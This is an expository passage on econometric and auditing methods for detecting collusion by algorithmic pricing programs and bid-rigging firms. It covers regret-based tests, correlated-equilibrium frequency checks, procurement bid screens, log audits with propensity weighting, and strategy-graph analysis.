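### Estimating costs by assuming that sellers have no regret

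Some economists assume that sellers learn well and use that assumption to estimate the sellers' costs. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) assume that each seller's external regret vanishes in the long run, without specifying which program the seller uses. Costs in their model can change from period to period, and a seller must have no regret at each cost level. They prove that sellers meet this condition exactly when the joint frequencies of prices, costs and market conditions approach the set of *Bayes coarse correlated equilibria*, which extend coarse correlated equilibria to games where players have private information. Their estimate is the set of all cost distributions that could have produced the observed prices in such an equilibrium. An earlier version with the same title, by Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021), uses the stricter swap-regret condition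 and correlated equilibrium instead.

The method allows for sellers who are still learning, but this makes its estimates less precise. In a simulated market with a true average cost of 3, four million periods of data narrowed the average to between 2.83 and 3.15. With 500,000 periods, the estimated spread of costs could be as high as 9.30, although the true value was 1. These estimates allow for the slowest learning consistent with the theory. The simulated sellers learned much faster, and when Lomys and Magnolfi used the sellers' actual regret, 100,000 periods gave far more precise estimates.

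They also apply the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, using 259,102 daily observations from 4,980 sellers in the second half of 2023. They estimate that the two largest sellers' cost for a phone was on average about $56 to $90 below its price on Decluttr, a rival site. These sellers' average markups were $21 to $51. On Gazelle, a more centralised resale site, markups on three popular models ranged from $58 to $136.

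The method generally uses joint frequencies, but the Swappa application needs less data because it assumes that a seller's costs and prices are both independent of its competitors' prices. Each seller's own price frequencies are then enough to estimate its costs, given the overall distribution of competitors' prices and the chance of a sale at each combination of prices. Lomys and Magnolfi used matched daily prices to estimate those chances, and they report very similar results when they relax the independence assumption. An authority investigating collusion has more reason to doubt independence, since coordinated sellers would link their prices.

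These cost estimates also can't be used to test for regret, because they were chosen to make regret small. For the two sellers in the linear market who have no costs and fix a price of €80, the no-regret assumption would give an estimated cost of about €53 and a markup of €27, when the true markup is €80. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for markets with many sellers and regard collusion as a primary concern in concentrated markets.

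### Comparing models of conduct

The more common way to estimate markups, which Lomys and Magnolfi call the "demand approach", starts from estimated demand and assumes a form of conduct, such as Nash pricing. The analyst then calculates the costs at which sellers behaving that way would have charged the observed prices. An authority can do this for both competition and collusion and judge which set of costs is more believable.

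One price isn't enough to distinguish competition from collusion. In the linear market, €80 fits either competition at a cost of €53.33 or collusion at no cost. But suppose the same two sellers also charge €100 in a second town, where demand is higher and the demand formula has 60 in place of 48. Competition would require a cost of €66.67 in the second town and €53.33 in the first, while collusion would require a cost of zero in both. If the sellers supply both towns from the same warehouse at the same cost, collusion fits better.

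This comparison requires only each seller's usual price in each town and does not require a record of which prices occurred together. However, the authority can compare only the models it has thought of, so the result would also favour the collusion model if two programs had merely never learned to undercut each other.

The comparison also depends heavily on the demand estimates. In the formula used for both towns, each seller loses 0.9 customers for every euro it adds to its own price. If that figure were 0.82 in the second town, Nash pricing with a cost of about €53 would explain the prices in both towns.

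## When play or the market changes over time

Even with perfect estimates of costs and demand, an authority would be testing a record that covers months or years, during which pricing programs learn to price differently, price wars begin and end, and demand changes with the season. The theorem of Chambers and colleagues treats the whole record as one distribution of prices in one game. If sellers move from one correlated equilibrium of that game to another, they still pass the test. But a cartel that alternates between high prices and price wars can also pass, and competing sellers can fail if the game itself changes.

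### Learning that never settles

Hartline uses a cycle in rock-paper-scissors to show that play can fit a correlated equilibrium even when the players never stop switching. In the version described earlier, ties carry a large penalty. Two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last choice. If the first starts with rock and the second with scissors, the second switches to paper, then the first to scissors, then the second to rock, and so on, until after six rounds they are back where they began. In every round one player is losing and could gain by switching. But over a full cycle each of the six pairs without a tie occurs once, and mixing those six pairs equally is a correlated equilibrium.

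This is possible because swap regret is an average over the whole record, so the order of the rounds does not affect it. When every seller's swap regret goes to zero, the joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, but Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the frequencies need not approach any single point in that set.

Foster and Vohra found the first learning procedure with this property in 1997. Their players forecast what the others will do and choose the best reply to the forecast. The forecasts must be *calibrated*, meaning that when a player forecasts a 70% chance that its rival will charge H, the rival does so about 70% of the time. In the promotion game, a shop promotes when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to charge H. If its forecasts are calibrated, the rival charges H in at least half of those weeks, so the shop doesn't regret promoting.

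Hart and Mas-Colell's own procedure, *regret matching*, needs no forecasts. Each week the program calculates how much more per week it would have earned so far if it had replaced its current price with another one every time it charged it. It switches to that other price with probability

(average gain from the replacement) / μ

and otherwise keeps its current price. The number μ is large enough that the program never switches for certain.

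Suppose the two coffee-machine shops matched prices for a year, with 26 weeks at H and 26 at L, and then adopted this procedure with μ = 20. Replacing either price with the other would have added 0.5 a week, averaged over the year, so each shop now switches with a probability of 2.5%. If they are at HH and only the second shop switches, they move to HL, where neither gains by changing its price. Each week at HL then lowers each shop's calculated total gain from switching by 1. If neither switches for 26 weeks, these totals reach zero and the shops stay at HL for good. Some regret remains from the year of matching prices, but its average shrinks as the record grows.

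The tendency to keep the current price is essential. If each shop switched whenever another price looked better, two shops that started at HH would both move to LL, then both move back, and keep switching forever. They would always match prices, and so would pass the test without being in a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the same endless switching in a simple coordination game.

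Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses regret matching, the joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. A modified version works for programs that see only their own prices and profits. If these programs keep trying random prices at a small, constant rate, the frequencies approach only approximate correlated equilibria. A rival that knew a program was using the simple version could keep that program's regret from vanishing, although Hart and Mas-Colell also give a more complicated procedure that prevents this.

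### Pooling periods of equilibrium play

Sellers may also settle into one correlated equilibrium and later move to another. Suppose period k makes up a share wₖ of the record and has joint frequencies qₖ. For the pooled frequencies q, the incentive condition is

Σᵣ q(a, r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] = Σₖ wₖ · Σᵣ qₖ(a, r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] ≥ 0

If the frequencies in each period meet the condition, so does their weighted average. Mathematicians call a set with this property *convex*. For example, if the shops take turns for half a year and follow Aumann's distribution for the other half, each charges H about 58% of the time overall, and the pooled record passes. The set of Nash equilibria doesn't have this property, so sellers that drift from one Nash equilibrium to another can produce pooled frequencies that match no Nash equilibrium.

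So if the game stayed the same and the pooled frequencies fail the test, switching between correlated equilibria can't explain the failure, and the sellers must not have been in a correlated equilibrium for at least some of the time.

A pass is less informative, because pooling periods can hide regret. Calculating swap regret over the whole record allows only one replacement for each price, while calculating it period by period allows a different replacement in each period. A seller's pooled regret therefore can't exceed the average of its regrets in the separate periods, and it can be much lower.

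### A cartel with price wars

The cartel described earlier, which spent half its time in a price war, passed the test but earned each shop only 3 a week. Suppose the shops shorten the war, holding HH for 65 weeks and then charging LL for 35. Each shop then charges H 65% of the time, just within the passing range of one third to two thirds, and earns an average of 0.65 · 6 = 3.9 a week. That is more than the 3.5 it would earn in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so a cartel with long price wars can be more profitable than competition and still pass.

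Either phase would fail the test on its own. The shops match prices throughout, so their combined swap regret is 2 a week in both phases, but this does not show up in the pooled frequencies.

The cartel passes only if it spends at least a third of its time in price wars. If each war lasts seven weeks, a new one must start at least every 21 weeks. A more stable cartel would charge H too often to pass, so the test is better at catching cartels that rarely break down.

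### Splitting the record into windows

An authority that has each shop's totals for shorter periods can look for such phases. Suppose the cartel repeatedly holds HH for 13 weeks and then fights for seven. In any 20-week window, each shop charges H in exactly 13 weeks and passes the test. But if the authority splits those 20 weeks into two ten-week windows, at least one has seven or more weeks at H, which is too many to pass.

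Very short windows cause the opposite problem. In a one-week window, only HL and LH pass. Shops that follow Aumann's distribution would fail whenever the mediator suggested HH, even though they respond optimally to what they know.

The authority can avoid this by using the windows only to narrow down the joint frequencies. In the linear program, it gives each window its own joint distribution, which must fit that window's totals, but it applies the incentive constraints only to the pooled distribution. With one-week windows, this is the same as testing the joint frequencies directly.

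| What the shops did | Pooled totals | Each week tested alone | Weekly totals, incentives pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HH for 65 weeks, LL for 35** | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **HL for 30 weeks, LH for 20** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **HH, HL and LH equally often** | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Another reason not to test short windows separately is that they can fail by chance. Suppose each shop tosses its own coin every week to choose between H and L, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A ten-week window then has about a 17% chance of failing because one or both shops happen to choose one price too often. Over 100 weeks, the chance that at least one of the ten windows fails is about 85%. With two 50-week windows, that chance is under 1%. An authority that tries several window lengths and reports the one with the most failures will accuse innocent sellers even more often.

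Hartline and colleagues use windows for a different purpose. Their audit needs to know the probability with which a program chose each price in each round, which sellers may not have recorded or may not want to disclose. They suggest estimating it from the prices the program charged within a window of time. This works if the probabilities change slowly, as they do when a program has a small learning rate. Suppose no probability changes by more than ε from one round to the next. With T rounds and k prices, all the estimates are then within

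(4ε · ln(2Tk/δ))^(1/3)

of the true probabilities, with a chance of at least 1 − δ.

The cube root reflects a trade-off in which a longer window reduces random error by including more observed prices, but also gives the probabilities more time to change. With a million rounds, ten possible prices and changes of at most one in a million per round, the estimates are within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 1,000 rounds, two possible prices and changes of up to one in a thousand per round, the guaranteed margin is about 36 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

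A price war that breaks out overnight violates the assumption completely, because the probability of H falls from 1 to 0 in a single round. The authority would therefore need to know that a program learns slowly before relying on this method. Hartline and colleagues leave open how to test for that from the data.

### When the game itself changes

Pooling data from periods that are each in equilibrium is harmless only if the profit differences in the incentive condition are the same in every period. Suppose each coffee machine costs the shops €10 in the first half of the year and €18 in the second. With the demand figures used earlier, each shop can charge H in up to 67% of weeks in correlated equilibrium at the lower cost, and up to 88% at the higher one. Shops that charge H in 65% of weeks in the first half and 87% in the second therefore pass the test in each half. But over the whole year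 they charge H in 76% of weeks, which is above the 74% limit at the average cost of €14, so the pooled record fails.

An authority that knows when the cost changed can test the records from before and after the change separately. Splitting the record by date is less useful if the market changes back and forth from day to day.

Suppose the shops set prices daily and half of all days are busy. On a busy day, charging H earns a shop 2 more than promoting if its rival charges H, and 4 more if its rival promotes, so both shops charge H. On ordinary days they play the promotion game, and each independently charges H half the time. Neither shop can gain by changing its price, given what it knows. Over the year, each charges H on 75% of days.

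That is too often for the promotion game, where frequencies of 75% imply a combined regret of at least 0.5 a day. Using average profits doesn't help, because H is then better whatever the rival does, and the analyst would count every promotion as a mistake. Against a rival at H, a promotion gains 1 on ordinary days and loses 2 on busy ones, for an average loss of 0.5. Against a rival that is promoting, H is better by 1 or by 4, for an average of 2.5.

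The analyst would calculate a regret of at least 0.125 a day for each shop, although the true regret is zero. The error comes from averaging profits over all days, even though the shops promoted only on days when promoting could be profitable. As in the earlier example of busy and quiet weeks, dated prices without information on demand would make the error worse, raising the calculated regret to 0.375.

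### Actions recorded apart from the state of the market

The more general version of the frequency test that Doval and Eilat defined covers this case. The *state of the world* θ is here whether the day is busy, and the players may have any information about it, from none to complete. The unknown is a joint distribution π of actions and states. It must agree with the known share of days in each state, and for every seller i, price a and alternative b it must satisfy

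Σ over θ and r of π(a, r, θ) · [uᵢ(a, r, θ) − uᵢ(b, r, θ)] ≥ 0

Such a distribution is called a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The sellers pass the test if at least one such equilibrium matches how often each seller, taken separately, charged each price. The analyst needs to know the profits in each state and how often each state occurs, but not which prices the sellers charged in which state.

With two shops, two prices and two kinds of day, this linear program has eight unknowns. The table shows which frequencies pass if the two shops charge H equally often.

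| What the analyst assumes | Frequencies of H that pass | Result at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| **Every day is ordinary** | 33% to 67% | Fail |
| **Every day has average profits** | 100% | Fail |
| **Half the days are busy, and the shops know which** | 67% to 83% | Pass |
| **Half the days are busy, and the shops may have any information** | 62.5% to 100% | Pass |

The last range is wider because it includes shops that know less. For instance, two shops that couldn't tell busy days from ordinary ones would charge H every day. If an authority knows that the shops can recognise busy days, perhaps because those days follow the school calendar, it can use the narrower range.

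The same approach applies to a single decision maker. Doval and colleagues give the example of a judge who decides whether to grant bail. An analyst knows how often the judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would go on to reoffend. Whatever the judge learns about each defendant, the judge's beliefs must average out to the overall risk of reoffending, and each decision must be the best one given the judge's belief about that defendant.

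A shop whose rival always charges H is in a similar position. A promotion gains it 1 on an ordinary day and costs it 2 on a busy one, so it should promote only if it thinks the chance of a busy day is at most one third. Since half of all days are busy, its beliefs must average one half, so it can promote on at most 75% of days. It reaches that limit if it thinks the chance of a busy day is one third whenever it promotes and is certain the day is busy whenever it doesn't. If the shop always knew which days were busy, it would promote on 50% of days, and if it knew only that half of all days are busy, it would never promote.

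Doval and colleagues also characterise the prior beliefs that would make a single decision maker's frequencies consistent with some information. An authority could similarly ask what share of busy days would explain the two shops' frequency of 75%. If the shops know which days are busy, any share from 25% to 62.5% would. But if both shops choose H with the same frequency, anywhere from one third to 100%, some share of busy days would explain it. Unless the authority has separate evidence on how often demand was high, such as visitor numbers or sales of other products, shops could use busy days to excuse almost any frequency of high prices.

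The audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues does not require specifying the states. Demand can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, because the audit uses the program's own random choices to estimate what other prices would have earned. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of promoting in some round, does promote, and makes a sale. The audit counts this as ten sales at the promotional price. If the program charges H instead, the audit counts no sales at the promotional price for that round. Each estimate is far off, but the errors average out over many rounds.

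The audit needs a lot of data. Suppose a program uses two prices, each with a probability of at least 10% in every round. The authority wants 95% confidence that the audit will pass a seller whose regret is at most 5% of the highest price and fail one whose regret is at least 10%. The audit then needs about two million rounds under the paper's formula. A shop that changed its price weekly would take about 38,000 years to reach that number, so Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit for online markets with frequent transactions.

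### Sampling error

The frequency test needs less data, but an authority must still allow for sampling error if it checked prices in only some weeks of the year, or if it wants to infer from the one year it observed how the programs tend to behave. Counts that cover every week describe that year exactly.

Applied literally, the test can fail even sellers that are playing an equilibrium. In the earlier example with loyal customers, the only correlated equilibrium has each seller charging each of three prices exactly a third of the time. No seller can pass with a full year of weekly prices, because 52 isn't divisible by three. If both sellers use one price in 18 weeks and the other two in 17 weeks each, they fail even though the smallest regret consistent with those frequencies is less than €0.50 a week per seller, compared with a profit of about €231. The authority should therefore allow some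 regret, and allow more when the record is short. Hart and Mas-Colell note that a learning program's expected regret after t periods falls in proportion to 1/√t, and that no program can guarantee a faster rate.

Now suppose a shop charges H in 70% of the periods in the authority's sample, slightly more than the limit of two thirds. If the periods are independent, the standard error of a frequency s in T periods is

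√(s(1 − s)/T)

With 100 periods the standard error is 0.046, larger than the gap of 0.033 between 0.70 and the limit. With 1,000 periods it is 0.014, and the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. The authority would need about 760 independent periods, or more than 14 years of weekly prices, for the gap to equal two standard errors.

The test uses both shops' frequencies, so its precision also depends on how often they charge H together, which the authority doesn't know. If each shop charges H 70% of the time, the estimated combined regret is 0.2 a week. With 100 periods, the standard error of that estimate is 0.15 if the shops promote together as rarely as possible and 0.27 if they always charge the same price.

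A better test is to calculate how likely the result would be if the shops were in a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's distribution, in which the shops never promote at the same time, is the only correlated equilibrium at the upper limit. Each week then has either one or two shops at H, so their combined count varies less than it would if they chose independently. Two shops that are each at H in 70% of weeks have a combined count of 140 over 100 weeks. In 100 independent draws from Aumann's distribution, the count is at least 140 about one time in ten. In 1,000 draws, it is at least 1,400 less than one time in 100,000.

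Real prices are rarely independent from one period to the next. Suppose a shop follows H with H 94% of the time and L with L 86% of the time. In the long run it charges H in 70% of periods, but the correlation between one period's price and the next is 0.8. The standard error is then three times as large as it would be with independent prices, about 0.14 with 100 periods and 0.043 with 1,000. Those 1,000 periods contain about as much information on the frequency of H as 111 independent ones. Recording prices more often doesn't solve the problem. If a program changes its price once a week, hourly records produce 168 times as many observations but add no information about how often it chooses H.

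An authority with joint records can test for approximate equilibrium even in large games. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2017) shows that a small number of independent draws from a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium can be enough for the observed distribution of action combinations to be an approximate equilibrium itself, even with many players and actions.

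A calculation for the coarse condition shows why. The authority only has to estimate each seller's average gain from switching to each fixed price, not the frequency of every combination of prices. With two sellers and ten prices each, there are 20 averages to estimate. By a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1,200 independent periods are enough to keep the error in all of them below 10% of the highest possible profit, with 95% confidence. With five sellers, there are 100,000 price combinations instead of 100, but only 50 averages to estimate, and about 1,400 periods are enough.

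## Which further records separate collusion from competition

If an authority can match the sellers' prices by date, it can calculate each seller's actual swap regret instead of the smallest regret that fits the data. Matched prices don't show whether the sellers agreed on them, or what a program would have done if a rival had cut its price. To learn more about either, the authority needs losing bids, logs from inside the programs, or the programs themselves.

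### Matching prices by date

For the two coffee-machine shops, the authority only has to check that HL and LH each occurred at least as often as HH and at least as often as LL. In a larger game, the analyst checks each incentive constraint using the observed joint frequencies. Hartline points out that in auctions, an analyst who knows the rules and every bid can calculate the exact effect of a different bid.

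The direct check is too strict if the authority wants to judge how the programs generally behave. Suppose each shop chooses H or L independently with equal probability, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the year ends with 14 weeks at HH, 14 at LL, and 12 each at HL and LH. The shops fail the check, although each one's regret is only 0.08 a week. Shops playing this equilibrium would fail by chance in about four years out of five, so the authority should look at the size of the regret.

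The authority can learn more from public tenders than from the shops' prices, because bids usually vary continuously and the record can include losing bids.

### Bids that costs don't explain

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, study tenders in which each firm knows its own cost but not its rivals'. They derive two conditions that competing firms' bids should meet. The first, *conditional independence*, is that one firm's bid should not help to predict another's once the analyst accounts for everything the firms publicly know about one another's costs. The second, *exchangeability*, is that a firm's bid should depend on what it knows about its rivals' costs, but not on who those rivals are. A firm's bids violate the second condition if it bids less aggressively against one nearby competitor than against another whose costs appear the same.

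They tested both conditions on 450 bids for 138 contracts to reseal roads in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota. They first estimated how each firm's bid depended on its distance from the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and capacity. They tested independence by checking whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids were correlated. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other at least four times, four failed the independence test and another failed the exchangeability test.

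At the 5% significance level, about one of the 23 pairs would fail the independence test by chance. Three of the five suspicious pairs rarely bid against each other. The other two both included Astech, the largest firm, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. In one of these pairs, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of −0.52, so one firm tended to bid higher than predicted when the other bid lower. Firms that take turns submitting phoney bids would produce this pattern.

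The results depend on having data on every cost the firms know about. Bajari and Ye at first left out each firm's experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the test. Contractors then told them that it helps to know the local regulations, and when they included experience, most pairs passed. Without it, the firms' shared knowledge would have looked like collusion, much as shared knowledge of busy weeks can in the promotion game.

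A careful cartel can meet both conditions. Bajari and Ye describe a cartel in which every firm works out its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. The bids remain independent and exchangeable. They are also exactly what competing firms would bid if all their costs were 10% higher, so checking the equilibrium conditions directly wouldn't expose the cartel either. The authority would need separate evidence on costs. Bajari and Ye obtained such evidence by asking two industry experts what profit margins were realistic. The margins implied by collusion were much higher than the experts thought plausible, so the comparison strongly favoured competition, even for the two suspicious pairs.

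### Missing close bids

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, test whether firms could have earned more by changing all their bids in the same way. If every firm bids as well as it can with the information it has, no such change should raise a firm's profit on average. This holds whatever the information is, so the test doesn't need a record of what firms knew.

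Their data cover about 7,100 auctions run by Japanese cities and 78,000 run by the national government. In both sets, very few losing bids were just above the winning bid, so winners could have asked for slightly more without losing many contracts. Suppose a firm raises all its bids by 1%. Its profit on each contract it still wins rises by at least 1%, because its cost can't be negative. For competing firms, the increase must therefore reduce the number of wins by about 1% or more. In parts of the Japanese data, it would have reduced them by almost nothing, which is evidence against competition that requires no information about costs.

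Small bid cuts also looked profitable. Half of the losing bids in the city auctions were within 2% of the best competing bid (measured as a share of the reserve price, the most the buyer will pay). Cutting a bid by 2% would have multiplied a firm's chance of winning by about 4.5. That would have raised its expected profit unless its cost was above about 97% of its original bid.

The case based on cuts is weaker in one respect. Chassang and colleagues assume that winning a contract doesn't affect a firm's later costs, but a builder that won 4.5 times as many contracts might run out of workers and machines. This objection doesn't apply to the missing close bids, because a firm that asked for slightly more wouldn't win any extra work.

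Evidence from known cartels supports reading missing bids as a sign of collusion. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. In three of the groups, the gap above the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group, which supplied prestressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. The gap was also much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price than among those above 90%, as expected if cartels produce both high bids and isolated winning bids. Still, Chassang and colleagues don't treat every failed test as proof of collusion.

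### Who wins the close contests

Other tests examine which firm wins when the two lowest bids are nearly equal. In the national auctions, the reserve price was secret, and the firms bid again if every bid was above it. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first-round bids were almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time. Under competition, the runner-up in a near tie would have close to an even chance of underbidding the first-round leader in the second round. A cartel that had already chosen the winner would produce the observed pattern, because the other firms would bid only to appear to compete.

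The same idea helps explain why firms take turns winning. Bid rotation can be innocent if a firm that has just won a large contract has less spare capacity, and so higher costs. But then its bid should already reflect those higher costs. If the two lowest bids are almost equal, the winner should be no more likely than the runner-up to have had little recent work. In Japanese public works auctions, narrow winners had less recent work than narrow losers, which points to an agreed rotation.

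Similarly, a firm may keep winning the same contract because it is closest to the customer. Chassang and Kawai apply the test to school milk auctions in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati colluded in the 1980s by letting each firm keep its existing customers. In the Cincinnati auctions, narrow winners were far more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier. Elsewhere in Ohio, existing suppliers also won more often, but narrow winners were about as likely as narrow losers to be the existing supplier.

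These tests need losing bids and close contests, so they wouldn't work for the two shops, which choose between only two prices and don't compete for a single buyer. Chassang and Kawai say that even in procurement, suspicious bids often aren't grounds for legal action on their own, though they sometimes justify further investigation.

Cartels may also learn to pass such tests. Kawai and Nakabayashi compared firms targeted by an intervention against bid rigging with a control group. The targeted firms' later bids passed the test for rigging, but the evidence suggested they were still colluding and had started to hide it. The test that uses each firm's frequencies separately would be even easier to evade. For example, two shops that each charge the regular price in 36 weeks of the year fail it, but they could pass if each ran two more promotions.

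A cartel might even use a test to threaten disloyal members with trouble from the authority. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) prove that "safe tests" do not create new collusive equilibria or harm competitive industries. Chassang and colleagues explain that tests can have this property if they are valid whatever information the firms have. A test that competing firms can fail because of an unrecorded cost does not offer this protection.

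### Auditing one seller's log

The methods described so far need records from several sellers. The audit that Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024 needs only one seller's log and does not require a model of demand. For each round, the log records the price, the resulting sales, and the probability the program assigned to each possible price.

Suppose a program has no costs, and in each of 1,000 rounds it charges €80 with probability 90% and €60 with probability 10%. It sells at most one unit per round. It charges €80 in 900 rounds and makes 450 sales, and it charges €60 in 100 rounds and makes 90 sales. The auditor divides the number of sales at each price by the probability of that price, as described earlier (*propensity weighting*). The 450 sales count as 500 and the 90 sales count as 900. So the auditor estimates that the program would have made a sale in 50% of all rounds at €80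 and in 90% at €60.

Charging €60 would therefore have earned €54 a round on average, against €40 for charging €80. The program charged €80 in 90% of rounds, so replacing €80 with €60 would have added 0.9 × €14 = €12.60 a round, which is the program's estimated swap regret. The auditor did not need to know rivals' prices, because they affected the seller only through its sales.

In this example the auditor could have ignored the probabilities and compared average sales at the two prices, but that would be misleading if the program chose prices according to demand. Suppose half of all rounds are busy and half are quiet, and the promotional price always makes a sale in a busy round but only 20% of the time in a quiet one. If the program promotes with probability 10% in busy rounds and 90% in quiet ones, its promotions make a sale only 28% of the time. Propensity weighting counts each promotional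 sale in a busy round ten times and each one in a quiet round about 1.1 times, which gives 60%, the correct average over all rounds.

For each price the program used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most and adds up the gains. If the seller's cost is unknown, the auditor repeats this over the plausible range and keeps the lowest total, as described earlier. Let r be the target level of regret. The seller passes if

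estimated regret + margin of error ≤ 2r

With k possible prices, a highest price of P, and a probability of at least π for every price in every round, the margin after T rounds is at most

k · P · (1/π + 1) · √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

where α is the accepted chance of error. The margin counts against the seller, so a log with too little information fails. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the margin is about €177 with 95% confidence, more than twice the highest price. No seller could pass with so short a log.

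The margin shrinks to r once the number of rounds reaches

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

With that many rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α. A seller in between may get either result. The table shows how many rounds the formula requires for 95% confidence.

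| Possible prices | Lowest probability of any price | Target regret, as a share of the highest price | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 49 million |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 166 million |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 6.8 billion |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 169 billion |

Making the target five times as strict requires 25 times as many rounds. Rare experiments increase the number of rounds almost as much, because each sale at a rarely used price gets a very large weight, so a few lucky sales can distort the estimate. If the list of prices is longer, they also can't all have a high probability.

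Any program can generate the required data by sometimes replacing its chosen price with a random one. Hartline and colleagues prove that this adds at most kπ times the highest price to the program's regret per round, provided it still performs well when it sits out some rounds. But with ten prices, giving each a probability of at least 1% means choosing at random in 10% of rounds. In the worst case, that adds 10% of the highest price to the seller's regret per round, twice the looser target in the table. Experimenting less would require even more rounds.

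The seller must also show that it really drew its prices from the logged probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues say modern cryptography makes possible.

The audit tests each seller separately, so it would pass the good learner in the earlier example and fail the rival that drew its prices at random.

### Prices the program never tried

The 2024 audit can't estimate the profit from a price that has no chance of being chosen. But a seller may avoid some prices for ordinary reasons, for example by always charging €2.99 instead of €3.00. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues extended the audit to this kind of seller by assuming the worst case for any price the seller left out.

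*Pessimistic regret* is the highest regret that fits the log, assuming only that raising a price never increases sales. An untried price can then sell at most as much as the closest lower price that the program tried. If the program tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that the untried price would have sold in every round. Skipping €3.00 adds almost nothing to the pessimistic regret of a seller that tried €2.99, since €3.00 could have earned at most one cent more per sale.

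Larger gaps between tested prices raise the estimated regret more. In the earlier example, the program tried €60 and €80 but nothing in between. The auditor estimated that €60 would sell in 90% of rounds, so under the pessimistic rule €79 might have sold as often, earning €71.10 a round. Counting only the rounds at €80, the seller's estimated regret rises from €12.60 to at least 0.9 × 31.10, or about €28.

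A seller that never changes its price will almost never pass the audit, even if it is competing. Suppose two sellers of an identical good have costs of €60 per unit, and both always charge €61, the lowest whole-euro price that makes a profit. Each sells in half the rounds and earns an average of €0.50 a round. If prices can go up to €100, the auditor must allow that a price of €100 might also have sold half the time, earning €20 a round. The seller fails, although it would actually have lost every sale at €100. Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit can't certify some competitive sellers, because they think sellers should have to provide enough data to show that they compete.

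The refined audit needs as many rounds as the original for a given lowest probability, but that probability is now the lowest among only the prices the program used. No audit that reliably detects persistent regret can be more lenient towards sellers that leave out prices, so better statistics alone won't remove the need for sellers to experiment.

The formal safety margin is also very large compared with the regret the audit is meant to detect. In the 2025 simulation described earlier, two Q-learning programs chose among 19 prices for a million rounds and experimented in 1% of them. The formula would give a margin of more than 100 times the highest price, so the full pass rule would have failed every seller.

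If the authority made the audit easier to pass by checking only external regret, it could let collusive prices through. Hartline and colleagues construct a market where this happens even though neither seller has private information about demand. One seller exploits the other's mean-based program, of the kind described earlier, so that both charge more than in any correlated equilibrium for a fixed share of the rounds. Both earn more than in equilibrium, and both sellers' external regret vanishes.

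### Forcing a price cut

Both audits rely on rounds that took place. A threat of punishment that always deters price cuts leaves no trace in the sellers' prices, and it leaves none in a seller's log unless the program happened to experiment.

If the authority can run both programs in a test environment, it can force one to cut its price, then check how the rival responds and whether the cut is profitable. Calvano and colleagues did this with their simulated sellers.

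One forced price cut shows the response in only one situation. Hartline and colleagues (2024) doubt that an authority could test enough situations, because real pricing programs may react to many changing inputs. They also warn that a seller could hide collusive behaviour from the test, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test conditions.

### Mapping every response

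If a program responds only to a limited number of past prices, the authority can check every case. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose freezing the programs so that they stop learning, then recording what each one would charge after every possible combination of recent prices. The results form a *strategy graph*, in which each point is a combination of past prices and an arrow leads from it to the combination that the programs would charge next. The arrows always lead eventually to a combination that repeats or to a repeating cycle, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the *attractor*.

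With two sellers, two prices (high and low), and one period of memory, the graph has four points. The table compares four rules that both programs might follow. In the fifth column, the bottleneck is the point outside the attractor that lies on the most paths to the attractor. The number is how many paths pass through that point, including the one that starts there. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this number *maximum betweenness*. When the graph has separate parts, they calculate it only for the largest.

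| Rule | After both high | After different prices | After both low | Paths through the bottleneck | Arrows into the attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always charge the low price** | Both low | Both low | Both low | 1 | 4 |
| **Always charge the high price** | Both high | Both high | Both high | 1 | 4 |
| **Punish a cut for one period** | Both high | Both low | Both high | 3 | 2 |
| **Punish a cut forever** | Both high | Both low | Both low | 1 | 3 |

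If the last three pairs of programs start at the high price, they stay there, so you can't tell them apart even with a complete dated price record. You can see the one-period punishment in the graph, because every path from another combination back to high prices passes through the point where both prices are low.

The graph doesn't distinguish programs that always charge the high price from those that always charge the low one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn leave the points unlabelled so that the authority doesn't need to know which prices are competitive. An authority that also knew the prices could easily tell them apart.

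Permanent punishment is harder to detect with these measures. The high-price point is a small, separate part of the graph, and the largest part looks like competition, so the measures don't identify the 27 of the 101 equilibria described earlier that have permanent threats. If the points were labelled, an auditor could find the threat by starting from the high price, changing one seller's price, and following the arrows.

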